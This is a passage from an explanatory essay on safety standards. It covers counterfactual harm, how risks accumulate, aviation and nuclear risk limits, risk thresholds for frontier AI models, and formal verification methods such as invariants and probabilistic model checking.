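where U is the person's utility and the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default might have led to. The maximum ensures that only cases in which the default would have been better count as harm. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

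If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody and benefits 30% of patients. Treatment 2 benefits 40% and harms 10%, because half of the people it kills would have survived without it. Benefit minus harm is 30 percentage points for both treatments, and Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Someone who maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments. If we subtract λ times the expected harm from expected utility, Treatment 1 scores higher for any positive λ.

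We need a causal model to make this distinction. A clinical trial can measure death rates, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

Richens and colleagues also show how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which also multiplies any loss by 20. One that penalizes variance never makes the $10 trade, because it can lower the variance only by shrinking or canceling the investment. It treats market swings that would have happened anyway as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never reduces her expected return.

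One theorem shows that if a system's objective depends only on actions and outcomes, some change in the environment would make pursuing that objective cause needless harm, even if the system retrains. Its assumptions are mild, but it doesn't show that such changes are common.

How much harm an action does depends heavily on the default it is compared with. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, even though half the patients die. Richens and colleagues can reply that their method also counts the lives saved. With only Treatment 2 available, treating scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, where λ is the weight on harm, and not treating scores 0.5, so treating is better unless λ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues use values of 10 and 100 for λ when choosing drug doses, so the objection has some force.

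Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, the level of well-being below which a person counts as harmed, and compare each action with all the alternatives. If the default is being cured and the effects of the treatments are independent, Treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, Treatment 1 harms 16% (those who die under it but would have lived under Treatment 2), and withholding treatment harms 46%. Richens and colleagues object that this approach sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is practical to compute only in very simple models.

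The baseline is especially important when every option is bad. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe an autonomous car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. The driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the stationary car.

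| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did harm occur? | Yes |
| Is Bob worse off than if the car had done nothing? | No |
| Is Bob worse off than if the car had alerted him? | Yes, if he is right about his driving |

Under their definition, the car harms Bob because hitting the fence caused his injury. But it doesn't *strictly* harm him if its only alternative was to do nothing, since that would have been worse. If the car could also have alerted him, and he is right about his driving, then the car does strictly harm him.

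The safety test "harm occurs" is easier to check because it requires no model of what would have happened otherwise, but it rejects every policy when some injury is unavoidable. The test "worse than doing nothing" allows the car to hit the fence, but it also allows the car to do nothing and hit the stationary car. A better baseline might be what a competent driver would do, though this requires defining competence.

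### How risks accumulate

If policy A's trips are independent, the chance of completing n trips without an accident is 0.999999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one accident is about 0.1% over a thousand trips and 63% over a million. To keep that chance at or below 0.1% over a million trips, the owner would have to limit the risk per trip to about one in a billion.

Beyond that point, the probability of at least one accident becomes less informative. It rises from 63% to 99.995% between one million and ten million trips, while the expected number of accidents rises from one to ten. An owner who expects accidents should therefore limit their number or the total expected harm.

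The 63% figure assumes that accidents on different trips are independent. Suppose instead that one robot in a thousand has a hidden defect that causes an accident on one trip in a thousand, and the rest are safe. A new robot's risk on its first trip is still one in a million. But its chance of having any accident over a million trips is only about 0.1%, which is the chance that it has the defect. The expected number of accidents is still one if defective robots keep running after an accident, since each would have about a thousand. The supplier's figure of one in a million per trip is true in both cases.

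Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, handle dependence by defining the risk at each step given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then exactly the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step. In the fleet with hidden defects, this conditional risk falls over time, because a robot with a long clean record probably isn't defective.

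A low average chance of catastrophe doesn't guarantee a low total chance. Suppose a learning robot's risk of catastrophe is 1/2 on its first trip, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. Its average risk per trip approaches zero, but its chance of surviving a million trips is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which is about one in a million. If the risks fell faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, its chance of surviving would stay above one half however many trips it made. Even if a system becomes safer with experience, its risk has to fall fast enough to keep the total chance of catastrophe small.

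A possibilistic guarantee doesn't weaken over many trips. If an accident is impossible on every trip, it is impossible over a million trips. But to maintain the guarantee, each step must also leave the robot in a state from which it can stay safe. Rolling onto a steep ramp hits nobody, but if the brakes may not hold there, every action on the ramp could end in a collision with people at the bottom. A test that covers only the next step would allow the robot onto the ramp, where no action is acceptable.

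To rule this out, engineers need a set of states that contains no bad states and in which every state has at least one action that cannot lead outside the set. A robot that starts in this set and takes only such actions will never leave it. This guarantee holds only within the model, so if each trip has a small chance of meeting something the model omits, that risk still accumulates over many trips.

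### Two acts that pass alone and fail together

Accumulation also creates a problem for limits on individual acts. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) as an objection to moral theories that absolutely prohibit certain acts. Such a theory might allow an act if its probability of breaking the prohibition is below a threshold.

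In their example, two skiers ski down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The theory permits killing deliberate attackers but never people who endanger others unknowingly. Suppose the threshold for the risk of killing someone who is unaware of the danger is 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware. Shooting either skier alone is acceptable, but the chance that at least one of them is unaware is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so shooting both is forbidden. It would be odd to judge the shots separately, because a good enough marksman could kill both skiers with one bullet, and the number of bullets shouldn't matter.

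Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues from the principle that if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" conditions exclude cases where the effect of one act depends on the other. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb while cutting both sets it off, but the skiers' cases are not linked in this way.

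In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves a general result for theories that judge each risky act by a fixed limit, whatever the alternatives. The limit can apply to a probability, an expected value or a variance. If such a theory permits some risks, forbids some acts that aren't certain to break a prohibition, and always gives a verdict, it can't also treat equivalent acts alike in every case. The expected-harm test therefore has the same problem as a probability limit if we apply it to single acts. With a limit of 0.0005 units, two acts at 0.0004 each pass when judged separately, but their combined expected harm of 0.0008 is over the limit.

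### Separate choices, budgets and whole plans

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, suggests that a theory with absolute prohibitions should judge each choice separately. If the marksman could have spared either skier, he makes two choices and may shoot both, even with one bullet. If he can only kill both or neither, he makes a single choice with a 7.84% risk and may not shoot. Tarsney accepts that this difference is hard to believe. The approach also allows someone to take a thousand independent 1% risks of killing an innocent person, although the chance that at least one of them dies is about 99.996%. That makes the approach unsuitable as a safety standard for a system that acts thousands of times a day.

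We could instead limit the risk to each person. The philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed this, and it allows both shots because neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongly killed. Huemer objects with a case from a just war in which the limit is 10%. A soldier can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Either would end the war. The limit forbids the first option but allows the second, since each resident's risk is only 10%. A limit per person can still help share risks fairly, but it can't replace a limit on total risk.

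Another reply is to set a risk budget for an agent's whole life. Shooting one skier uses 4 of the 5 percentage points, so the second shot would exceed the budget. Huemer objects that what someone may do would then depend on irrelevant history. One jury might be allowed to convict at 95% certainty, while another would need 99% because it had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence. If all juries shared one budget, the required certainty would climb toward 100% as trials went on.

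A limit on total risk is less strange for a machine than for a jury. An owner who sets a risk budget for a robot has good reason to stop it once the budget is used up, and a shield can enforce this step by step. But someone has to decide what counts as one agent. If each robot has its own budget, buying more robots increases the total risk allowed, and if a software update resets the budget, the limit may never apply. A budget can also block a very valuable action late in a robot's life because the robot took risks for small gains earlier.

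Evaluating whole plans in advance avoids that last problem. A test that already covers a whole trip can also cover an entire deployment. The plan to shoot both skiers then fails at 7.84%, and the plan to shoot one passes. These verdicts are consistent because the test never approved each shot regardless of the other. However, applying the limit still sacrifices ten people to avoid 3.84 percentage points of added risk. The limit must also suit the length of the plan, since a useful policy that runs for long enough will eventually exceed almost any fixed limit.

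Huemer's own solution has no threshold. If the certainty of breaking a rule counts against an act with weight W, a probability p of breaking it counts with weight p × W. Suppose W is measured in lives saved. One shot is right if 0.04W is less than 10, so W must be less than 250. Both shots are right if 0.08W is less than 20, which is the same condition. Two acts that are worthwhile separately therefore remain worthwhile together, as long as their harms and benefits add up. But a large enough benefit can now justify breaking any rule, and the outcome again depends on the score for the worst harms.

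Capping the benefits can preserve an absolute prohibition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never be worth more than 100, while killing an innocent person counts as a harm of 1,000. Saving any number of lives then can't justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10%. However, the cap brings back Jackson and Smith's problem in another form. Two acts that each carry a 9% risk and a benefit of 95 are acceptable alone, because each has an expected harm of 90. They are unacceptable together, because their expected harm is 180 and their combined benefit can't exceed 100.

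## Numerical risk limits in engineering and AI policy

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have set numerical limits on risk for decades. They also require designs to survive certain failures, however improbable, so they combine a probabilistic test with something close to a possibilistic one.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts system failures by how bad their effects would be and requires worse failures to be less probable. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers of airliners on how to comply, gives these limits:

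| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress or injuries among passengers | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures applies to each type of failure separately. It comes from a rough calculation based on earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them caused by system failures. To do no worse, a new design could have a total risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour from system failures, which regulators divided among an assumed 100 types of catastrophic failure. If all aircraft of one model fly a total of 100 million hours,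 a type of failure exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of ever happening, and 100 such types would cause about ten accidents.

The FAA also requires manufacturers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to show that the result wouldn't be catastrophic. A valve that fails once in a trillion hours meets the numerical limit, but if its failure alone would bring down the aircraft, the design is normally unacceptable. The FAA therefore applies a possibilistic test to single failures and relies on probabilities for combinations of failures.

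Requiring a backup also makes the numbers easier to check. Nobody can test a valve for a trillion hours, but a manufacturer can measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours with a few million hours of testing. If two independent pumps each fail at that rate, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. The weak point is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other pump, the probability of losing both is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit.

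A backup can also fail unnoticed, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster rather than the two counted in the safety analysis. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a binding rule, closed a gap in the earlier regulations by requiring manufacturers to limit the likelihood of any catastrophic combination of two failures if either could stay hidden for more than one flight.

Even the single-failure rule has exceptions. The FAA may accept a potentially catastrophic single failure if it would be catastrophic only in extremely rare conditions, or if it is physically too implausible to expect. This cutoff resembles the *de minimis* principle, but engineers apply it by judgment. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead of probabilities, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate them.

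The single-failure rule is older than the numerical limits, which the FAA introduced in 1982 as aircraft systems became more complex. The agency still treats these limits as a supplement to engineering judgment and generally won't accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear plants to withstand a list of postulated accidents, called *design-basis accidents*, without losing the systems that protect public health and safety (NRC, *Design-basis accident*). This requirement applies in full to every accident on the list, however improbable.

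But probability helps determine which accidents are on the list. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes other accident sequences as possible but "too unlikely" for designers to have considered fully. The NRC still analyzes them to learn what a design can withstand. A possibilistic test of a reactor therefore depends on an earlier, partly probabilistic decision about what to count as possible.

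*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, would make this decision more explicit. Its new definitions and guidance would sort events by how often the initial fault or external shock occurs. According to the NRC's public meeting slides, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), applicants would analyze design-basis events with traditional conservative methods and rarer events under realistic assumptions, while the rarest would get no regulatory treatment unless another regulation specifically covers them. The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

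A cutoff for each event has the same weakness as the *de minimis* principle because the discarded risks may add up. An applicant could also split a common event into enough rare ones that each falls below the cutoff, so the rules for grouping events, which the NRC's draft guidance covers, matter as much as the cutoff.

The numerical limits on reactor accidents are less strict than they may appear. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that in 1983 the agency adopted a trial objective: a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The final 1986 policy left this out. It kept two public health objectives, one of which is that an average person living within a mile of a plant should have a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents.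 It also proposed, for further study, a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should be less likely than one in a million per reactor per year.

One in 10,000 later reappeared as a subsidiary objective for core damage. NRC (1997) proposed using this objective in guidelines for decisions about individual plants. The safety goals are for judging regulations in general, and the 1986 policy states that they are not meant to be the sole basis for a licensing decision. If 100 reactors each ran for 40 years exactly at the core-damage objective, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 33%.

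In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed separate limits for melting the fuel and for releasing radioactive material afterward. It had good reason not to rely on one very small number, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it difficult to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than one in 10,000 per year. At exactly that meltdown rate, the guideline for large releases is met only if the containment fails in fewer than one meltdown in a hundred.

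The NRC's new licensing framework for advanced reactors keeps both kinds of test. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), applicants must show that a design-basis accident would give someone at the edge of the site a radiation dose of no more than 25 rem in two hours. For other accidents, they must show several layers of protection and use overall measures of risk.

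### From risk limits to capability thresholds

The most detailed proposal for using numerical risk limits in AI policy is *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which covers the most capable general-purpose systems. A *risk threshold* is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. A *capability threshold* is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that requires a developer to add safeguards once its model has it.

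Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a *risk model*, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm, and uses it to set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would become too high without further safeguards. Developers then make most of their decisions by testing capabilities, which is easier than estimating risk.

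Suppose 20 criminal groups a year each try once to shut down a power grid, with a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of shutdowns is 0.02 a year. If the risk threshold allows an AI model to add at most 0.01 expected shutdowns a year, and the number of groups stays the same, the model must not raise each group's chance of success above 0.15%. The developer would then look for test results that correspond to this much help.

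But suppose the model is so easy to use that 20 more groups try. Even if no group's chance of success improves, the expected number of shutdowns rises to 0.04 a year, which is twice the permitted increase. A test of how much the model helps one group would not detect this. Capability thresholds therefore need revision when the number of attackers or the strength of defenses changes, even if the model stays the same.

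One advantage of risk thresholds is that they apply directly to the harm people care about. A company can use them to treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, whereas if it sets a capability threshold for each by intuition, it may accept far more risk from one than from the other. Setting limits in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. Regulators can use risk thresholds to limit risk without prescribing particular safeguards, so developers can look for cheaper or better ones.

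The main argument against numerical risk limits is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, researchers have a poor understanding of why models fail, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. A strict limit also rewards a company for producing a low estimate. To make estimates harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, and say regulators could check the estimates.

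Copying a limit from another industry doesn't settle how much risk to accept, because existing limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000. For harms that already occur, such as cyberattacks, a limit also needs a baseline from which to measure added risk. If each company counts only the risk that its model adds to what competitors will release anyway, every company can justify a reckless release by pointing to the others.

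Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. If a model exceeds a threshold, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They want risk thresholds to play a larger part if risk estimates improve.

### Whether a capability threshold is about possibility

A capability threshold can serve a possibilistic or a probabilistic standard, depending on how the developer sets it. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. They warned that this possibilistic reasoning could make thresholds too restrictive, because criminals may lack access to the model or defenses may improve. A threshold derived from a risk limit, as in the power-grid example, is a convenient substitute for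 a probabilistic test.

A language model under ordinary sampling can produce any response, so staying below a capability threshold doesn't show that harm is impossible. When a threshold describes what a model "can" do, the word must therefore mean something like "often enough to be useful". Evaluators measure how often a model succeeds at a task and choose the success rate that counts as having the capability.

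Exceeding the threshold also does not make a model unacceptable. The developer may proceed with adequate safeguards, and whether they are adequate depends on how much remaining risk is acceptable. A company that has never set a risk limit must decide that at this point.

### What companies and the EU require

At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors.

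Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2, 2026. In the text of the code published by the institute, signatories commit to specifying when "systemic" (large-scale) risks are acceptable, and must decide on that basis whether to develop, release or use a model.

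However, the code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on capabilities, and compare their risk estimates with those tiers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts this with the usual practice of testing capabilities without estimating the risk. The code adopts much of what Koessler and colleagues proposed, except for a common limit on risk.

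One clause of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes close to a possibilistic standard. It recognizes that companies will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. But this clause concerns the choice of method, and companies don't have to rule out all risk before releasing a model.

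METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for companies based on a draft of the code. Its example of an unacceptable tier for cyberattacks describes a model that can autonomously carry out attacks of a certain sophistication. The template lists the probability of harm, test results and a safety margin among the things a company considers when defining such a tier, but it doesn't set a maximum probability.

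The developers' own frameworks are similar. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions in force in November 2025 at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the five sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, and neither does the version Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

Two of the frameworks contain relevant numbers. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries in tests. This limit provides little information about the probability of harm. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

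### Attempts to calculate the risk

Several research groups have tried to supply the missing probabilities, mainly for cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using *Bayesian networks* and works through the example of phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or other secrets. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it.

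A small network with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a phishing message is convincing with probability 0.6 if the criminal uses AI and 0.2 otherwise. The recipient gives away a password with probability 0.1 if the message is convincing and 0.02 if it isn't. Then

P(password stolen, with AI) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068

P(password stolen, without AI) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036

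AI therefore multiplies the success rate by about 1.9. If experts think the 0.6 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, the multiplier ranges from about 1.2 to 2.6. Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from evidence. If half of all phishing messages involve AI, a stolen password raises the probability that the criminal used AI from 50% to about 65%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) attempts this on a larger scale, with nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The inputs are scores on two tests of hacking ability and judgments of what those scores mean for real attacks. Human experts made some of the judgments, revising their estimates over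 several rounds, and language models playing the part of experts made the others. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total risk.

This method represents disagreement among the experts better than a single figure would. It can't correct an error that they all share, and simulated experts may repeat errors in their training data. The uncertainty also grows as the estimates are multiplied. If four estimates have independent errors, each typically a factor of three in either direction, their product is typically off by a factor of about nine. If all four are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 81.

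### Whether a guess is better than no number

A risk estimate like 0.3% looks like a measurement even when it comes from a few people's opinions, and a company can adjust the inputs until the total falls below the limit. A regulator therefore has reason to doubt such estimates but should not necessarily ignore them.

Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model. A company that refuses to state a number still makes that judgment, but others find it harder to challenge. With a written estimate, a critic can say that the company assumed too few attackers, or that one step is much easier than the company thinks.

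The NRC's advisory committee reached a similar view in 1987. It acknowledged that risk analysis suffered from poor data, imperfect understanding of the physics and "inevitable incompleteness". It still expected regulators and industry to make more balanced and consistent decisions with risk analysis and safety goals than without them. The comparison with AI is limited, because reactor engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and these parts don't change their behavior to defeat a safeguard.

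Even a poor estimate can be useful if the decision doesn't depend on its exact value. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a major attack in a year. An estimate of 3% to 30% is entirely above the limit, and an estimate of 0.001% to 0.1% is entirely below it, provided the ranges reflect the real uncertainty. If the estimate is 0.1% to 10%, the company can't tell whether the risk is within the limit, so it needs either better evidence or a rule for acting without it. The FAA has such a rule for evacuation equipment and specifies safeguards directly when nobody can calculate the probabilities.

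### A limit of fifty percent

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a far looser limit in *What does it mean for an AGI to be "safe"?* (2022). An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of what people can do. Following his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He notes that this definition doesn't require certainty or proof, and he doubts that researchers will be able to prove much about such systems.

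This is a probabilistic test with λ set to 0.5 and an extreme definition of harm. A system exactly at the limit would cause at least 500 million deaths in expectation, so no regulator of aircraft or reactors would accept it. Soares uses the figure to show how far he thinks researchers are from success, since he expects AGI to destroy humanity by default. He also wants the system to be powerful enough to end the period in which other AI systems threaten humanity. Without this requirement, a useless system could easily pass, just as the warehouse robot passes every test by staying at its charging point.

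Soares expects that anyone who could build such a useful system with a risk below 50% would have solved most of the problem and could soon make the risk much lower. He compares this to a randomized computation that gives the right answer slightly more than half the time, which can be made far more reliable by repeating it. For example, if each run is right 60% of the time, the majority answer from 101 independent runs is right about 98% of the time.

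The analogy is weaker for an AGI because it depends on the runs being independent and wrong answers being harmless. Copies of one system may share the same flaw, and there may be no second run after a failure that kills a billion people. Soares could still be right that the remaining work would be easier, but the improvement would have to come from understanding and fixing the flaws, and a 50% limit doesn't require anyone to do that before deployment.

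## Formal verification of impossibility and of probability bounds

Soares doubts that anyone will prove much about an AGI, but engineers can already prove useful things about simpler systems. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets its specification. Some methods show that a bad state can't occur, while others calculate the probability that it will.

### Violations that show up in finite time

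*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the requirements on a program into two kinds. A *safety* property states that something will not happen, such as "the robot never touches a person." A *liveness* property states that something must happen, such as "the robot eventually delivers the box." Policy C, which leaves the robot at its charging point, has this safety property but not this liveness property.

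*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety and liveness. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A set P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to an execution in P. Any violation therefore happens at an identifiable moment. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to an execution in P.

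If a robot blocking a fire exit must eventually move, we can never observe a violation, because it might still leave in the next minute. If it must move within ten minutes, we can observe a violation after ten minutes, so this rule is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Checking a limit on probability, such as "at most one trip in a thousand ends in a collision", requires different mathematics. The limit concerns the distribution over all trips, so no single trip can violate it.

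### Proving that a bad state can't occur

When several programs or robots run at once, their steps can interleave in so many ways that, as Lamport points out, exhaustive testing is impossible. The usual alternative is to find an *inductive invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. If the condition also excludes every bad state, no bad state can occur.

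Lamport's first example is a program that passes messages through a buffer of limited size. Essentially the same program could manage a shelf with room for ten boxes. Robot 1 puts boxes on the shelf and Robot 2 takes them off, each at its own pace. The counter s records how many boxes Robot 1 has put on, and r records how many Robot 2 has taken off. Both robots repeat three steps:

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
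|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go on if s − r is below 10, otherwise check again | Go on if s − r is above 0, otherwise check again |
| 2 | Put a box on the shelf | Take a box off the shelf |
| 3 | Add 1 to s | Add 1 to r |

We want to prove that n, the number of boxes on the shelf, always stays between 0 and 10. This condition isn't inductive by itself. Suppose there are ten boxes on the shelf and Robot 1 has just passed its check. The condition is true, but the next step puts an eleventh box on a full shelf. The real system never gets into that situation, but "n is between 0 and 10" doesn't rule it out. We need a stronger condition that includes how far each robot has got:

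- n equals s − r, plus 1 if Robot 1 has put down a box and not yet counted it, minus 1 if Robot 2 has taken a box and not yet counted it.
- s − r is at most 10, and at most 9 while Robot 1 is on step 2 or 3.
- s − r is at least 0, and at least 1 while Robot 2 is on step 2 or 3.

All of this is true at the start, when the shelf is empty, both counters are zero and both robots are on step 1. Robot 1 passes its check only if s − r is at most 9. Putting down a box raises n by one and leaves one uncounted box, so the first line stays true. Counting the box raises s − r by one, to at most 10, just as Robot 1 returns to step 1. Robot 2's steps work the same way in reverse. Neither robot can break the other's limit, because Robot 1 only raises s − r and Robot 2 only lowers it.

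The condition is therefore always true, and the limit on n follows from it. If Robot 1 has an uncounted box, s − r is at most 9, so n is at most 10. If it doesn't, n is at most s − r, which is at most 10. A similar argument shows that n never falls below 0.

The proof needs only six short checks, even though s and r can grow without limit and the system has infinitely many states. It uses no probabilities, so it remains valid even if Robot 1 takes every turn for an hour. The hard part is finding the right invariant, which can then be checked routinely.

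### Calculating how probable a bad state is

*Probabilistic model checking* starts from a model with transition probabilities. Its requirements are often written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language introduced by the computer scientists Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, explain PCTL and an extension that adds up rewards or costs. With that extension, we can write all three tests of acceptable behavior in the same language:

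| Test | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilistic | P≤0 [F bad] | The probability of ever reaching a bad state is 0 |
| Probabilistic | P≤λ [F bad] | The probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most λ |
| Expected-harm | R≤η [F end] | The expected harm before the trip ends is at most η |

The F stands for "at some point in the future".

Suppose a robot's trip has four states: driving, skidding, docked and collided. Each minute, a driving robot keeps driving with probability 0.89, reaches the dock with probability 0.1 and starts to skid with probability 0.01. A skidding robot resumes driving with probability 0.95 and collides with probability 0.05. The trip ends when the robot docks or collides.

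A *graph search* determines whether a collision is possible. We work backward from "collided" and find an arrow from "skidding" to "collided" and another from "driving" to "skidding", so the robot fails the possibilistic test.

To find out how probable a collision is, let d be the probability of eventually colliding from "driving" and k the same probability from "skidding". It is 0 from "docked" and 1 from "collided". Each state's probability is the average of the probabilities of the states that can follow it, so

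d = 0.89d + 0.1 × 0 + 0.01k

k = 0.95d + 0.05 × 1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.1005d = 0.0005, so d = 1/201, or about 0.5%. The equations cover infinitely many trajectories, since the robot can skid and recover any number of times before the trip ends. The robot passes the probabilistic test with a limit of 1% and fails it with a limit of 0.1%.

Like the new floor coating, better brakes would lower d without changing the result of the graph search. Barriers that removed the arrow from "skidding" to "collided" would make a collision impossible, and the graph search would show this without any arithmetic.

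Model checkers use both methods. They first use graph search to find the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, and then solve equations for the rest. Kwiatkowska and Parker note that this avoids rounding errors in those states. If a solver returned 10⁻¹⁷, we would not know whether the true answer was zero. The graph search also ensures that the equations have a unique solution. For example, a docked robot stays docked, so the equation for its probability is x = x, which every number satisfies unless the graph search has already set x to 0.

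Some of the probabilities may be unknown. Perhaps a collision after a skid is possible only if someone is standing nearby, and nobody knows how often that happens. Engineers can then include both cases as open choices in an MDP and calculate the range of possible collision probabilities. Here the probability is 0 if nobody is ever nearby and 1/201 if someone always is. This combines the two standards, because the model treats the person's presence as merely possible and the skid as having a known probability.

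Model size can be an obstacle. Verification time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but ten robots with 1,000 positions each have 10³⁰ combined states. An invariant can make listing the states unnecessary, as it did for the shelf.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network has no readable program, but it is still a mathematical function, so we can try to prove things about its outputs. Suppose a tiny network sets the robot's speed, in meters per second, from the distance x to the nearest obstacle, in meters:

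speed = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The speed here rises with x up to 1 and then stays at 1. Suppose we want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5 at distances from 0 to 2 meters. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many distances.

*Bound propagation* calculates a range for each part of the network in turn. If x is between 0 and 2, the first ReLU is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the speed is between −1 and 2. This range is a *sound overapproximation* because it includes every speed the network can produce, along with some that it can't. The upper bound of 2 is too high to prove that the network stays within the limit, but that doesn't mean the network ever breaks it.

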